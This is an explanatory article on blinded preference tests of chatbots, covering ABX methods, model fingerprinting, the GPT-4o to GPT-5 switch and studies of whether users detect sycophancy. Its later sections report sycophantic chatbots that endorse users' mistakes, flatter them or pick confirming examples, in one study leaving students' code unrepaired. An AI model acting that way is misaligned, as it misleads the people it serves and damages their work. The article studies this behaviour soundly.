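1. The tester draws prompts at random from the kind of conversation that matters, such as requests for personal advice, and sets some aside as references.
2. Both models answer the reference prompts. The participant reads these conversations under the headings A and B.
3. One of the models, chosen by a coin toss, answers a new prompt. The participant sees this answer as X.
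4. The participant says whether X came from A or B. The tester repeats this with more new prompts and does not reveal the right answers until the end.

The prompts for X must be new because participants could otherwise match answers by content. If A recommended Lisbon for a weekend away and X also recommends Lisbon, a participant can answer correctly without having learned anything about how A talks.

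Suppose a participant gets 26 of 40 trials right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With many participants, it is better to give different people different prompts, since any one answer may be unusually typical of its model.

In some trials, both sets of references should come from the same model. People should then do no better than chance at matching X to the right set. If they do better, something other than the model is revealing the answer, such as the day the tester collected each set.

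A model that takes over a conversation tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies, so longer conversations need extra care. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had various models take over after another model had written the first four replies. When DeepSeek wrote a whole conversation, a text classifier could tell that its fifth reply was not by Claude Sonnet 97% of the time. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, this rate fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Some of the earlier model's influence remained six turns later.

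A user who switches models halfway through a chat may therefore underestimate how different the models are. Tian's remedy is to compare the reply with the other model's continuation of the same conversation. In an ABX test with long conversations, both models should likewise continue from the same opening, or each should write all its own replies.

### How well software identifies models

Software is very good at telling models apart from the text they write. In Suh and Chang (2026), *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, classifiers identified which of three small open models had taken part in a conversation. They were right 98% to 99% of the time when given the model's own text. When given the user's side, which another model had written, they were right only 51% to 54% of the time when choosing between two models.

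Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a single answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier still reached 88.9% after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, which suggests that much of the difference was in the words the chatbots used. Four sizes of one Qwen model were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also compared answers from one model using different methods of sampling words, and accuracy was between 50% and 60%, with chance at 50%.

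Very short answers can be enough to identify a model if there are many of them. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The method compares new answers with these profiles and picks the model most likely to have given them. For example, if one model usually says "petrichor" when asked to name a smell and the rest usually say "lavender", a single "petrichor" is strong evidence for that model. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. With five questions, accuracy was only 28.1%. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

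This evidence doesn't show that users would notice the differences. Someone asking for marriage advice won't learn which smell the model prefers, and few readers count how often an answer uses the word "the". A classifier can tell models apart by differences in their text that may have nothing to do with personality.

The latest models can identify other models without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which model had written each, without supplying a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. This ability is recent. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, found that models could recognise answers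 from their own family but mostly struggled with other families.

Removing the names may therefore not be enough to blind an LLM judge. A judge that can identify the company when asked might not use that information otherwise, but a tester can't assume that it won't.

Exact versions were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, though it was right 64% of the time for three older models. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public. That makes sense, because naming a version requires some familiarity with it. A user who could never name GPT-5 from one answer might still do well in an ABX test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o, because the test provides examples of both and requires only a comparison.

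### How well people do

No large published experiment seems to have measured how often ordinary users can tell which of two chatbots wrote an answer.

The closest evidence is a remark in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*. It says that Sun and colleagues, who built the five-chatbot classifier, were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves. Correcting for guessing gives 20% to 40%. If they compared the two models' answers side by side, d′ was between about 0.4 and 0.7. This is only a rough indication because it comes from a few specialists judging models from 2024.

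There is more evidence on whether people can tell AI from humans. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 people judged news articles by humans and six language models, and could not reliably tell the human articles from the AI ones. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in groups of three over text chat and then judged whether each teammate was human. They judged AI teammates to be human 358 times and AI 217 times. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.12, with a 95% interval that included zero. That d′ would mean about 53% correct answers in a paired test.

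But some people are excellent at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to sort 300 articles into human and AI writing. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. Practice probably explains part of the gap between these experiments, though their texts and tasks differed and a vote of five is more accurate than one person.

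If practice also helps people tell one model from another, heavy users will be the best at it, so hiding the names may work least well on them. They are also the people most likely to test models informally, complain about updates and have firm opinions about the companies.

Raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) could not distinguish AI texts from human ones in a blind test. But when they saw labels, they favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as AI by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. If chatbot users prefer Claude when they can see the models' names but fail to tell the same answers apart in a well-run ABX test, the names are the most likely explanation for their preference.

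### When the style gives away the name

Passing an ABX test shows that people can perceive a difference between two models, but they may not know which models they are comparing. A participant may learn that A is chatty and B is terse without knowing that A is Gemini. Blinding fails when people connect a style with a name they know, because their expectations about that name can then affect their judgements again.

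Models can also reveal their names when asked. *ARIA AI red team challenge* is a first-hand account of a test in which organisers hid three models behind pseudonyms. Two of the models gave their name and developer as soon as they were asked, and the third did so after one more prompt. Such answers can be false. Tian found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A participant who believes this may still show a label effect, by rating DeepSeek with ChatGPT's reputation in mind.

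A tester can delete these statements from finished answers without losing anything that matters. Hiding the style is harder. Sun and colleagues altered the answers of four small open models in several ways and trained a new classifier each time. Guessing would give 25%:

| Change to the answers | Classifier's accuracy | What raters can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | Nothing is lost |
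| Plain text, without lists or bold type | 91.4% | Layout and emphasis |
| One paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% | Length, and any warning or kind word that did not fit |
| Paraphrase by another model | 92.2% | The model's own wording, including much of its tone |
| Summary by another model | 57.5% | Nearly everything except the main points |

These classifiers were trained on thousands of altered answers. People have no such training and might fail to tell the models apart after much smaller alterations, though how much smaller is unclear. Removing the formatting and matching the length are still sensible precautions when the tester is not studying those features. A website where people voted between GPT-4o and GPT-5 shortened the answers for this reason.

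Each change also alters the comparison. One model might answer a question about a lump with two sentences of reassurance, while another adds a third sentence saying that it can't rule out cancer. A tester who cut both answers to two sentences would delete the candid part. Asking the models for short answers avoids the cut, but the test then covers only how they behave when asked to be brief.

Paraphrasing may be acceptable in a test of candour, where the substance matters most, but it makes little sense in a test of warmth. Even in a test of candour, someone has to check the paraphrases. In Tian's experiments, two annotators found that between 6% and 18% of the paraphrases had lost important content.

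Sometimes the feature that identifies a model is also what the tester wants to measure. Desai and colleagues asked the models to explain how they had identified each text. For news articles, the models associated GPT with pointing out gaps in the evidence and Gemini with inventing named sources and quotations. A reader could use either habit to recognise the model, but both also bear on candour. Editing them out would help keep the models' identities hidden, but it would also remove the differences in candour that the test is meant to measure.

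Another option is to leave the answers unedited and recruit people who have never used either model. They may notice the styles but won't know which model each belongs to. This can test whether one model seems warmer to newcomers, but not whether long-standing users are right that their chatbot has changed.

### Asking people to guess

Since no precaution is certain to work, the tester should check the blinding by asking each rater which model they think wrote which answers, with "don't know" as an option. The question should come after the last rating, because asking it earlier would encourage people to look for clues. It also helps to ask how sure they are and what they based their guess on.

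Suppose 200 people rate two models with the names hidden and are then asked which is which. Ninety are right, 50 are wrong and 60 say they don't know. If the 140 who guessed had no information, about 70 would be right. Ninety is far more than luck would normally produce, so some people recognised the models.

This does not yet show that the names influenced their ratings. Suppose raters who guess correctly find Claude 1.6 points warmer than ChatGPT, compared with 1.0 points for those who don't know and 0.4 for those who guess wrongly. There could be a real difference of 1.0 points and a label effect of 0.6 in favour of whichever model people believe is Claude. But people may instead assume that the warmer answers are Claude's. Those who found Claude's answers especially warm would then be more likely to guess correctly, which would produce the same pattern without any label effect. Medical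 researchers face this problem when patients who feel better guess that they got the real drug.

The clues people mention can help separate these explanations. If many say they recognised a particular layout, the tester can remove it and rerun the test. If they say "it was kinder", they may only be repeating their rating.

A better way to estimate how much guessing the names distorts the ratings is to measure the effect of the names separately, by showing other people the same answers with the names attached correctly or swapped. Suppose that correct names widen the gap in warmth by one point and swapped names narrow it by one point. If 90 of the 200 people in the blinded test guessed correctly and 50 guessed wrongly, their guesses would widen the average gap by about (90 − 50)/200 × 1, or 0.2 points. That could explain most of a blinded gap of 0.3 points, but little of a gap of 1.5 points.

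This calculation assumes that people react as strongly to a name they have guessed as to one they have read. They may react less if they are unsure of their guess, or more if they are devoted users who recognise a favourite model after one sentence. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation for heavy users alone if there are enough of them.

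## What blinded preference tests show

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many complained that the new model was cold. Several groups have since tested one or both models with the names hidden, so this impression can be compared with the results of blind tests.

### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and #Keep4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. Some users complained that the switch to GPT-5 had broken their way of working, while others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post whose writer credited GPT-4o with "warmth and understanding" and with help through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4o would return and called its sudden removal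 a mistake. The company also promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Even before then, people who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. Wu recounts that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the app could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through. Some users who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 that autumn may therefore have been reading GPT-5's responses in both cases.

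Protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; these figures include the 6% that did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

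Some of the anger was about losing the choice of model. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 28% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such demands. Expressions of grief were not clearly linked to the loss of choice. A user could therefore join the protest without finding GPT-5 cold.

These posts can't show how many users noticed a change in manner, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 over eight months, but also searched for that hashtag. The people complaining knew which model they were using, and all of them had used GPT-4o first.

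### Surge AI's double-blind test

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, paid for its own comparison of the two models. It hired 490 evaluators, who held 850 conversations that included sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. The evaluators wrote their own prompts and received answers from both models, labelled Model A and Model B. Surge shuffled the labels for each conversation.

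The evaluators judged each model on 13 points, including tone, emotional intelligence and sycophancy, and explained their judgements in writing. They also said which answer they preferred overall. The work took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

GPT-4o won 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ties. Surge's article first says that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, which fits these results, but its conclusion overstates them as a "clear preference".

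Leaving out the ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations and GPT-5 about 366, which makes 774 in total. If people had no overall preference, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the typical gap between the two totals would be √774, or about 28. The actual gap was 42:

*z = (408 − 366) / √774 ≈ 1.5*

A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.13), above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's share of the decided conversations runs from 49% to 56%, so GPT-4o may have had a modest lead or none.

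This calculation treats every conversation as independent, but the evaluators held 1.7 each on average. Someone who likes emoji in one conversation will probably like them in the next, so the 774 verdicts contain less information than verdicts from 774 different people. If they contained only as much information as four fifths that number of independent verdicts, *p* would be about 0.18. Surge would have needed about 2,700 decided conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of this size.

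The difference in sycophancy was much clearer. Evaluators flagged it in 9% of GPT-4o conversations and 2% of GPT-5 conversations, or roughly 77 conversations against 17. That gap is far too large to be due to chance.

They also described GPT-4o as more casual and GPT-5 as more professional, sometimes to the point of detachment. More than half of both models' responses sounded robotic to them, though fewer of GPT-4o's did. But GPT-5 asked more follow-up questions, which made some evaluators feel that it listened better. The users who called GPT-5 stiffer had therefore noticed a difference that evaluators also noticed without seeing the models' names.

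But people disagreed about whether they liked it. One evaluator, who had asked for help with social anxiety, found GPT-4o's praise for their bravery unnecessary. Another felt that GPT-4o was like a friend who understood their mood, and that GPT-5 gave useful advice but missed the vulnerability in the question. These opposite tastes may partly explain the nearly even split.

Surge had a commercial interest in showing that human evaluation reveals important differences, but no obvious reason to favour either model. It also left GPT-4o's emoji in the responses, which may have helped some evaluators recognise the model.

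A bigger limitation is that the evaluators were not the attached users who had complained. They were paid to choose a personal topic and discuss it with two unidentified models. Surge connected them through the API, so the models had no memories of them and no standing instructions from the ChatGPT app. The test shows what these evaluators thought of the models in a new conversation, but not whether GPT-5 seemed colder to someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year.

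### The anonymous voting site

Soon after GPT-5 launched, an anonymous developer built a website with a public blind test. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose between two answers in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5.

This seems to contradict Surge's result, but it is much weaker evidence. Visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to publish their results. A GPT-4o supporter who kept choosing GPT-5 might have stayed quiet out of embarrassment, or posted the result because it was surprising, so it is unclear which way the published results are biased.

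The developer also instructed both models to give short, unformatted answers so that people could not easily recognise them. This probably disadvantaged GPT-4o, since its supporters liked its warm, expansive style.

Individual visitors could still learn something about their own taste from the site if they chose enough rounds. The shortest test, at five rounds, shows little because someone with no preference would split them 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. In 20 rounds, the same person would choose one model at least 15 times only about 4% of the time.

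### Larger blinded comparisons

In HUMAINE, a project by the research-recruitment company Prolific, members of the public in the UK and US compare models with the names hidden. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Participants choose a topic and send each message to two models at once, for at least three turns. They then pick a winner or declare a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. One of these is communication style, which includes tone and personality.

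The first 23,404 participants declared a tie in 10% of overall verdicts, 17–20% of verdicts on communication style, depending on their age, and 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. People readily stated a preference about style, but the test included no identical pairs to show how often they would do so when there was no difference.

Participants' verdicts on style also partly reflect how much they liked the model overall. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner cast up to June 2026, found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five verdicts. Prolific calls this a halo effect. A participant who found a model's travel advice useful might also give it credit for a pleasant tone.

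In July 2026, GPT-5 ranked 42nd overall of 54 models on the HUMAINE leaderboard, while the later GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). Bhatia attributes the gap to how OpenAI tuned the models for conversation. The three GPT-5.6 models, then new, ranked 29th, 35th and 38th for communication style. People who voted against them often complained that they were brief or lacked warmth.

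These three were also the least flattering models that HUMAINE had measured, and Bhatia writes that this did not hurt them with voters. That is hard to reconcile with Prolific's own estimate from a month earlier that, after allowing for the models' general strength, an answer one standard deviation more flattering would win about 53% of otherwise even contests. The effect is small, but an unflattering model would still lose some votes.

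GPT-5's low rank does not show that the complaints of August 2025 were right. Bhatia groups the low-ranked version with models built mainly for reasoning and technical work, while Surge and the voting site used the chat version. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which Scale occasionally interrupted people's chats and asked them to choose between two answers, without naming the models. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first of 13 models, though GPT-4o was not among them.

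The two rankings also involved different competing models and different voters. HUMAINE's list includes models released up to ten months later, and its participants are a cross-section of the public. Scale's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree. A blind ranking is therefore specific to the model version, the competing models and the voters.

Scale's ranking is also adjusted for style, as is the ranking on Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Arena adjusts for an answer's length and its headings, bold type and lists. For length alone, the calculation is:

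*log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (length of A − length of B)*

If A wins 60% of its contests with B, its log-odds of winning are about 0.4. If the length term is also 0.4, then under the formula the models are equally strong and A's whole lead comes from its longer answers.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Arena, then called LMArena, tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had a much larger weight (0.238) than a very positive tone (0.029). The analysis is observational, so the cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

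Such adjustments are useful for comparing what models can do, but adjusting for tone, like editing the answers, can remove the personality differences a tester wants to measure. Testers also can't assume that all voters react to style in the same way. On HUMAINE, longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes another influence on votes that hiding the models' names does not remove. Since March 2026, the site has turned some ordinary chats into blind contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and Arena now corrects for this. They may have done so out of habit, or because a related model continues the conversation more smoothly.

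### The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke

The most famous case of a blind preference failing to predict how people would react to a replacement comes from the cola market. In 1975 Pepsi began inviting people in American shopping centres to taste two colas from plain white cups, and more of them chose Pepsi than Coke. Coca-Cola ran its own blind tests, in which a new, sweeter recipe beat both Pepsi and the existing Coke.

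On 23 April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its old recipe with the new one, which became known as New Coke. The company received more than 40,000 angry or disappointed calls and letters. A psychiatrist it hired to listen to the calls thought many people sounded as if a relative had died. After 79 days, Coca-Cola announced the return of the original.

Evidence from after the launch gave the blind taste tests some support. Surveys suggested that most regular Coke drinkers liked the new recipe. Gay Mullins, who led a campaign to bring back the old one, took two informal blind tests and either could not tell the colas apart or preferred the new one. But a blind test measures which drink people think tastes better, not how they would feel about losing the other.

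Coca-Cola had some warning of this. When its researchers asked people how they would feel if the new drink became Coca-Cola, about 10–12% were angry and said they might stop drinking Coke. A minority of that size hardly affects the average preference, but it can produce a large protest. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even a tiny share of them could have posted enough complaints to fill a hashtag, whatever the majority preferred.

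Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005) popularised the objection that people in the Pepsi Challenge took only a sip. The sweeter drink tends to win on the first sip, but its sweetness may become unpleasant over a whole can. Similarly, users may find a chatbot's compliments charming at first but tiresome after a hundred conversations.

Most blind tests of chatbots record impressions from brief use. The median conversation in HUMAINE lasted six turns, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such short conversations can't show whether a model's persona stays consistent over time. Surge's evaluators took longer, but they presumably spent much of that time writing explanations.

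A longer test could favour either model. Surge's result overstates how much people would like GPT-4o after a few months if they tire of flattery, but understates it if they come to trust a warm model more as they confide in it.

Longer tests would not fully answer the objection, because some of what users value is not in the answers. Wu concludes that part of GPT-4o's value to its supporters had developed through long use. Some had spent months learning how to get the best out of it. Others had given it a name, including a user in Lai's study who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A blind test excludes this history because it hides which model is answering.

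For many purposes it is right to exclude a user's history with a model, since that history can distort their judgement of how the model behaves. But the history can also be a good reason to prefer the model. Someone who could not tell their wedding ring from a copy would still have a reason not to swap them, and would be mistaken only if they claimed that the copy looked worse.

### What a blind preference can refute

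A blind preference test can refute a claim about which answers people like when they have only the answers to go on. It has little bearing on claims about one person's taste, a shared history or a company's conduct. The Surge result applies to some common claims about GPT-4o and GPT-5 as follows:

| Claim | What the Surge result implies |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone would prefer GPT-4o if they judged the answers alone | Refuted for these evaluators and topics, since GPT-5 won 43% of the conversations |
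| The preference for GPT-4o came entirely from its name | Unsettled, because evaluators who liked it could not see the name, but its overall lead may be chance |
| The two models have the same manner | Contradicted by the flags for sycophancy |
| I like GPT-4o's answers better | Untouched, because an average over other people can't show what one person likes |
| GPT-5 can't replace what I had built up with GPT-4o | Untouched, because no evaluator brought a shared history to the test |
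| OpenAI should have given users notice | Untouched, because this concerns the company's decision |

The most relevant judges would have been the attached users, comparing the two models on their own prompts and with their own saved memories, without being told which model was which. No such test seems to have been published, and it would now be difficult to run. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024, nine months before the protest began.

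## How well users judge a model's candour

Users can tell whether a reply is warm just by reading it, but to tell whether it is candid, they also have to know what the model should have told them. If a chatbot's summary of a lease leaves out a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent every month, a user who hasn't read the lease has no way of noticing.

Omissions can mislead people even when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. Some got examples from an ordinary GPT model and others got random even numbers. Of those with random examples, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share in the GPT group. Yet the GPT group grew slightly more confident over the rounds. The paper attributes this to sycophantic models picking examples that fit the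 user's guess. For example, someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might be shown 8, 10, 12, which does follow the real rule, but never 4, 26, 10, which would refute the guess.

Users' own opinions also make it harder for them to judge a model's candour. If they are sure they are right, they take the model's agreement as good judgement and its disagreement as a mistake.

### Two chatbots and 24 novices

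Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice sycophancy that damages their work. They gave 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning two programs to repair, each with four planted errors. One program trained a simple model to predict people's incomes, and the other trained one to predict wine quality.

Each student repaired one program with a high-sycophancy chatbot and the other with a low-sycophancy one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers balanced the order and did not mention that the chatbots, which both ran on GPT-4.1, differed. A separate model with access to the solutions checked the student's messages for mistaken beliefs and passed any it found to the chatbot. The researchers instructed the high-sycophancy chatbot to go along with these beliefs. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no such instruction and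 usually corrected them.

Students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score with the low-sycophancy chatbot, but 5% with the high-sycophancy one, which was not significantly better than no improvement. They still rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment.

The low-sycophancy chatbot did score better on three of the eight rating scales. Students felt that it had suggested more alternatives, that their program had improved more and that they had been more engaged. These differences were only just statistically significant, and one false positive among eight scales would not be surprising.

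In interviews afterwards, seven students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot merely confirming their ideas. Five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve, half of the students, noticed none. The paper's summary gives the share who detected no difference as 71%, but that figure includes the five who noticed other differences.

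Some students blamed themselves. One thought the high-sycophancy chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Prompts can change a model's answers a great deal, so this was a sensible guess, but students brought mistaken beliefs to both chatbots about equally often. Another student insisted that a program was not overfitting (memorising its training data instead of learning general patterns). The low-sycophancy chatbot correctly replied that it was, but the student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability because of it.

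Twenty-four people were enough to show the large difference in results, but too few to estimate precisely how many users miss sycophancy. If seven in 24 notice it, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The equal ratings also don't rule out a difference in perceived reliability, because Bo and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. Nobody used the same chatbot twice, so it is unknown how many students would have described a difference between identical ones.

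The conditions may also have made the sycophancy hard to spot. Fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and many students who at first reported no differences came up with some when the interviewer pressed them. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot in a familiar field. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sycophancy can ruin a novice's work without the novice noticing, but not that most users fail to notice it.

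### Agreement that passes for objectivity

Users can rarely check personal advice against a correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments. In one, 804 people read an AI's reply to an imagined dilemma. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Half of them chatted with a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half with a version instructed to treat them as unjustified.

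Participants also wrote their impressions, which GPT-4o searched for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. It found them in 7% of the comments on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the other, not a significant difference. According to a Stanford University news article (2026), participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, a sign that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

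That conclusion is too strong if it rests on the written comments. More than 90% of participants did not mention objectivity, and nobody had asked them about it. In the live chats, neither chatbot was candid, because each one's verdict was set before the user typed anything. Someone who found them equally objective was therefore not clearly wrong about the difference between them.

The rating scale closest to candour measures "moral trust", including whether the AI is truthful, genuine and has integrity. After the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic version, which always took the user's side, about 0.45 points higher on this scale, which runs from 0 to 7. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Part of the gap in moral trust may reflect warmth, since the scale also covers whether the AI is considerate.

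Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in conversations about politics. People saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Users' judgments of bias therefore reflect their own politics as well as the model, and two people with opposite views on immigration could read the same answer and disagree about whether the model is biased.

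The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* added an experiment with 801 people that varied who had supposedly written the reply. An AI had written all the replies, but half of the participants believed that theirs came from a person. This belief raised moral trust by about 1.1 points, at least as much as receiving a reply that took the participant's side (about 0.7 points). Still, the advice influenced participants just as much when they thought an AI had written it. Similarly, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a chatbot's supposed nationality changed trust but not persuasion.

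### Why some experiments find that people notice

Many users know that chatbots flatter people, but they evidently find it harder to notice when one is doing it. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the Stanford research, says in the university's article that many users know about the flattery. When asked, half of the students in the debugging experiment described chatbots in everyday life that had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them.

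*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Both had the same instructions on tone. After discussing a personal situation with one of them, 391 people rated the support they had received. In a random pair of users, one from each group, the sycophantic chatbot would get the higher rating about 70% of the time for recognising the user's strengths (*d* = 0.73) and 65% of the time for understanding and care (*d* = 0.54). For practical advice and new perspectives, the figure was about 52% (*d* = 0.07), which was not a detectable difference. Agreement therefore seems to create an impression of warmth even when researchers try to hold tone constant.

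In another experiment by the same researchers, participants had 12 conversations with one chatbot over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful and showed no sign of tiring of its agreement, although three weeks may be too short for that to happen.

At the end of those three weeks, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and these ratings matched the differences that the researchers had built in. This seems to contradict the experiments in which people failed to notice. The explanation probably lies in what the researchers asked:

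| Experiment | Difference between the chatbots | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | One endorsed mistakes and the other corrected them | Can you describe any differences? | 7 of 24 described sycophancy |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025), live chats | One took the user's side and the other opposed it | What was your impression of the AI? | Remarks about objectivity were about equally common |
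| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week experiment | One affirmed, one was neutral and one challenged | How much did it validate or challenge you? | Ratings matched the real differences |

Users can tell from the conversation alone whether a chatbot agreed with them, but they can judge its objectivity only if they know whether they deserved the agreement. This explains these results better than the strength of the difference between chatbots does. Cheng and colleagues used the starkest contrast of the three studies, with chatbots that reached opposite verdicts, yet users' remarks about objectivity did not reflect it. Surge AI's evaluators, who had to judge sycophancy explicitly, did flag it more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-5. Extreme flattery can be obvious even to users who aren't asked to look for it, as the public reaction to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed.

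Comparing models directly may also help users judge candour. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, for three messages each, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants were explaining their own favourite, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues' apparently opposite finding. The result shows only that a minority of users value being challenged and think of it as objectivity.

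Warning people about sycophancy has so far had little effect on how objective they think a chatbot is. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated it as slightly less objective than people who saw no banner did (*d* = −0.11). If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the warning would give the higher rating about 47% of the time. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference.

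The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right. The title overstates this result, because the data are consistent with a small reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. More importantly for judging candour, every participant used the sycophantic chatbot. The same banner might have lowered a candid chatbot's ratings just as much, which would mean it made people more suspicious without making them better judges.

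### Blunt tone and candid substance

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the replies varied in tone as well as in verdict. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so by that standard the critical replies were the candid ones. Half of the replies had a neutral, machine-like style, and half had the warm style of a close friend. The table shows moral trust in each kind of reply, in points above or below the neutral critical one:

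| | Neutral style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reply | 0 | +0.41 |
| Sycophantic reply | +0.61 | +0.39 |

People trusted the sycophantic reply more than the candid one when the style was neutral, but not when it was warm. Ratings of the reply's quality and of trust in the AI's competence showed a similar pattern, but not significantly, so the result needs to be replicated. It suggests that people may distrust a candid model partly because of how it delivers bad news. However, the warm style did not detectably change whether participants thought they were in the right, which depended on the reply's verdict.

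Confident wording can make a wrong answer look accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers with more or less assertive wording and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the more assertive answers. Users may therefore think a blunt model is more honest than it is.

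Users also disagree about what a friendly tone means. Three students in the debugging experiment associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others said that friendliness encouraged them to ask questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, which supports the first group's suspicion. But tone is a poor guide when users can change it in the settings, as they can with ChatGPT's presets.

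### Impressions beside measured behaviour

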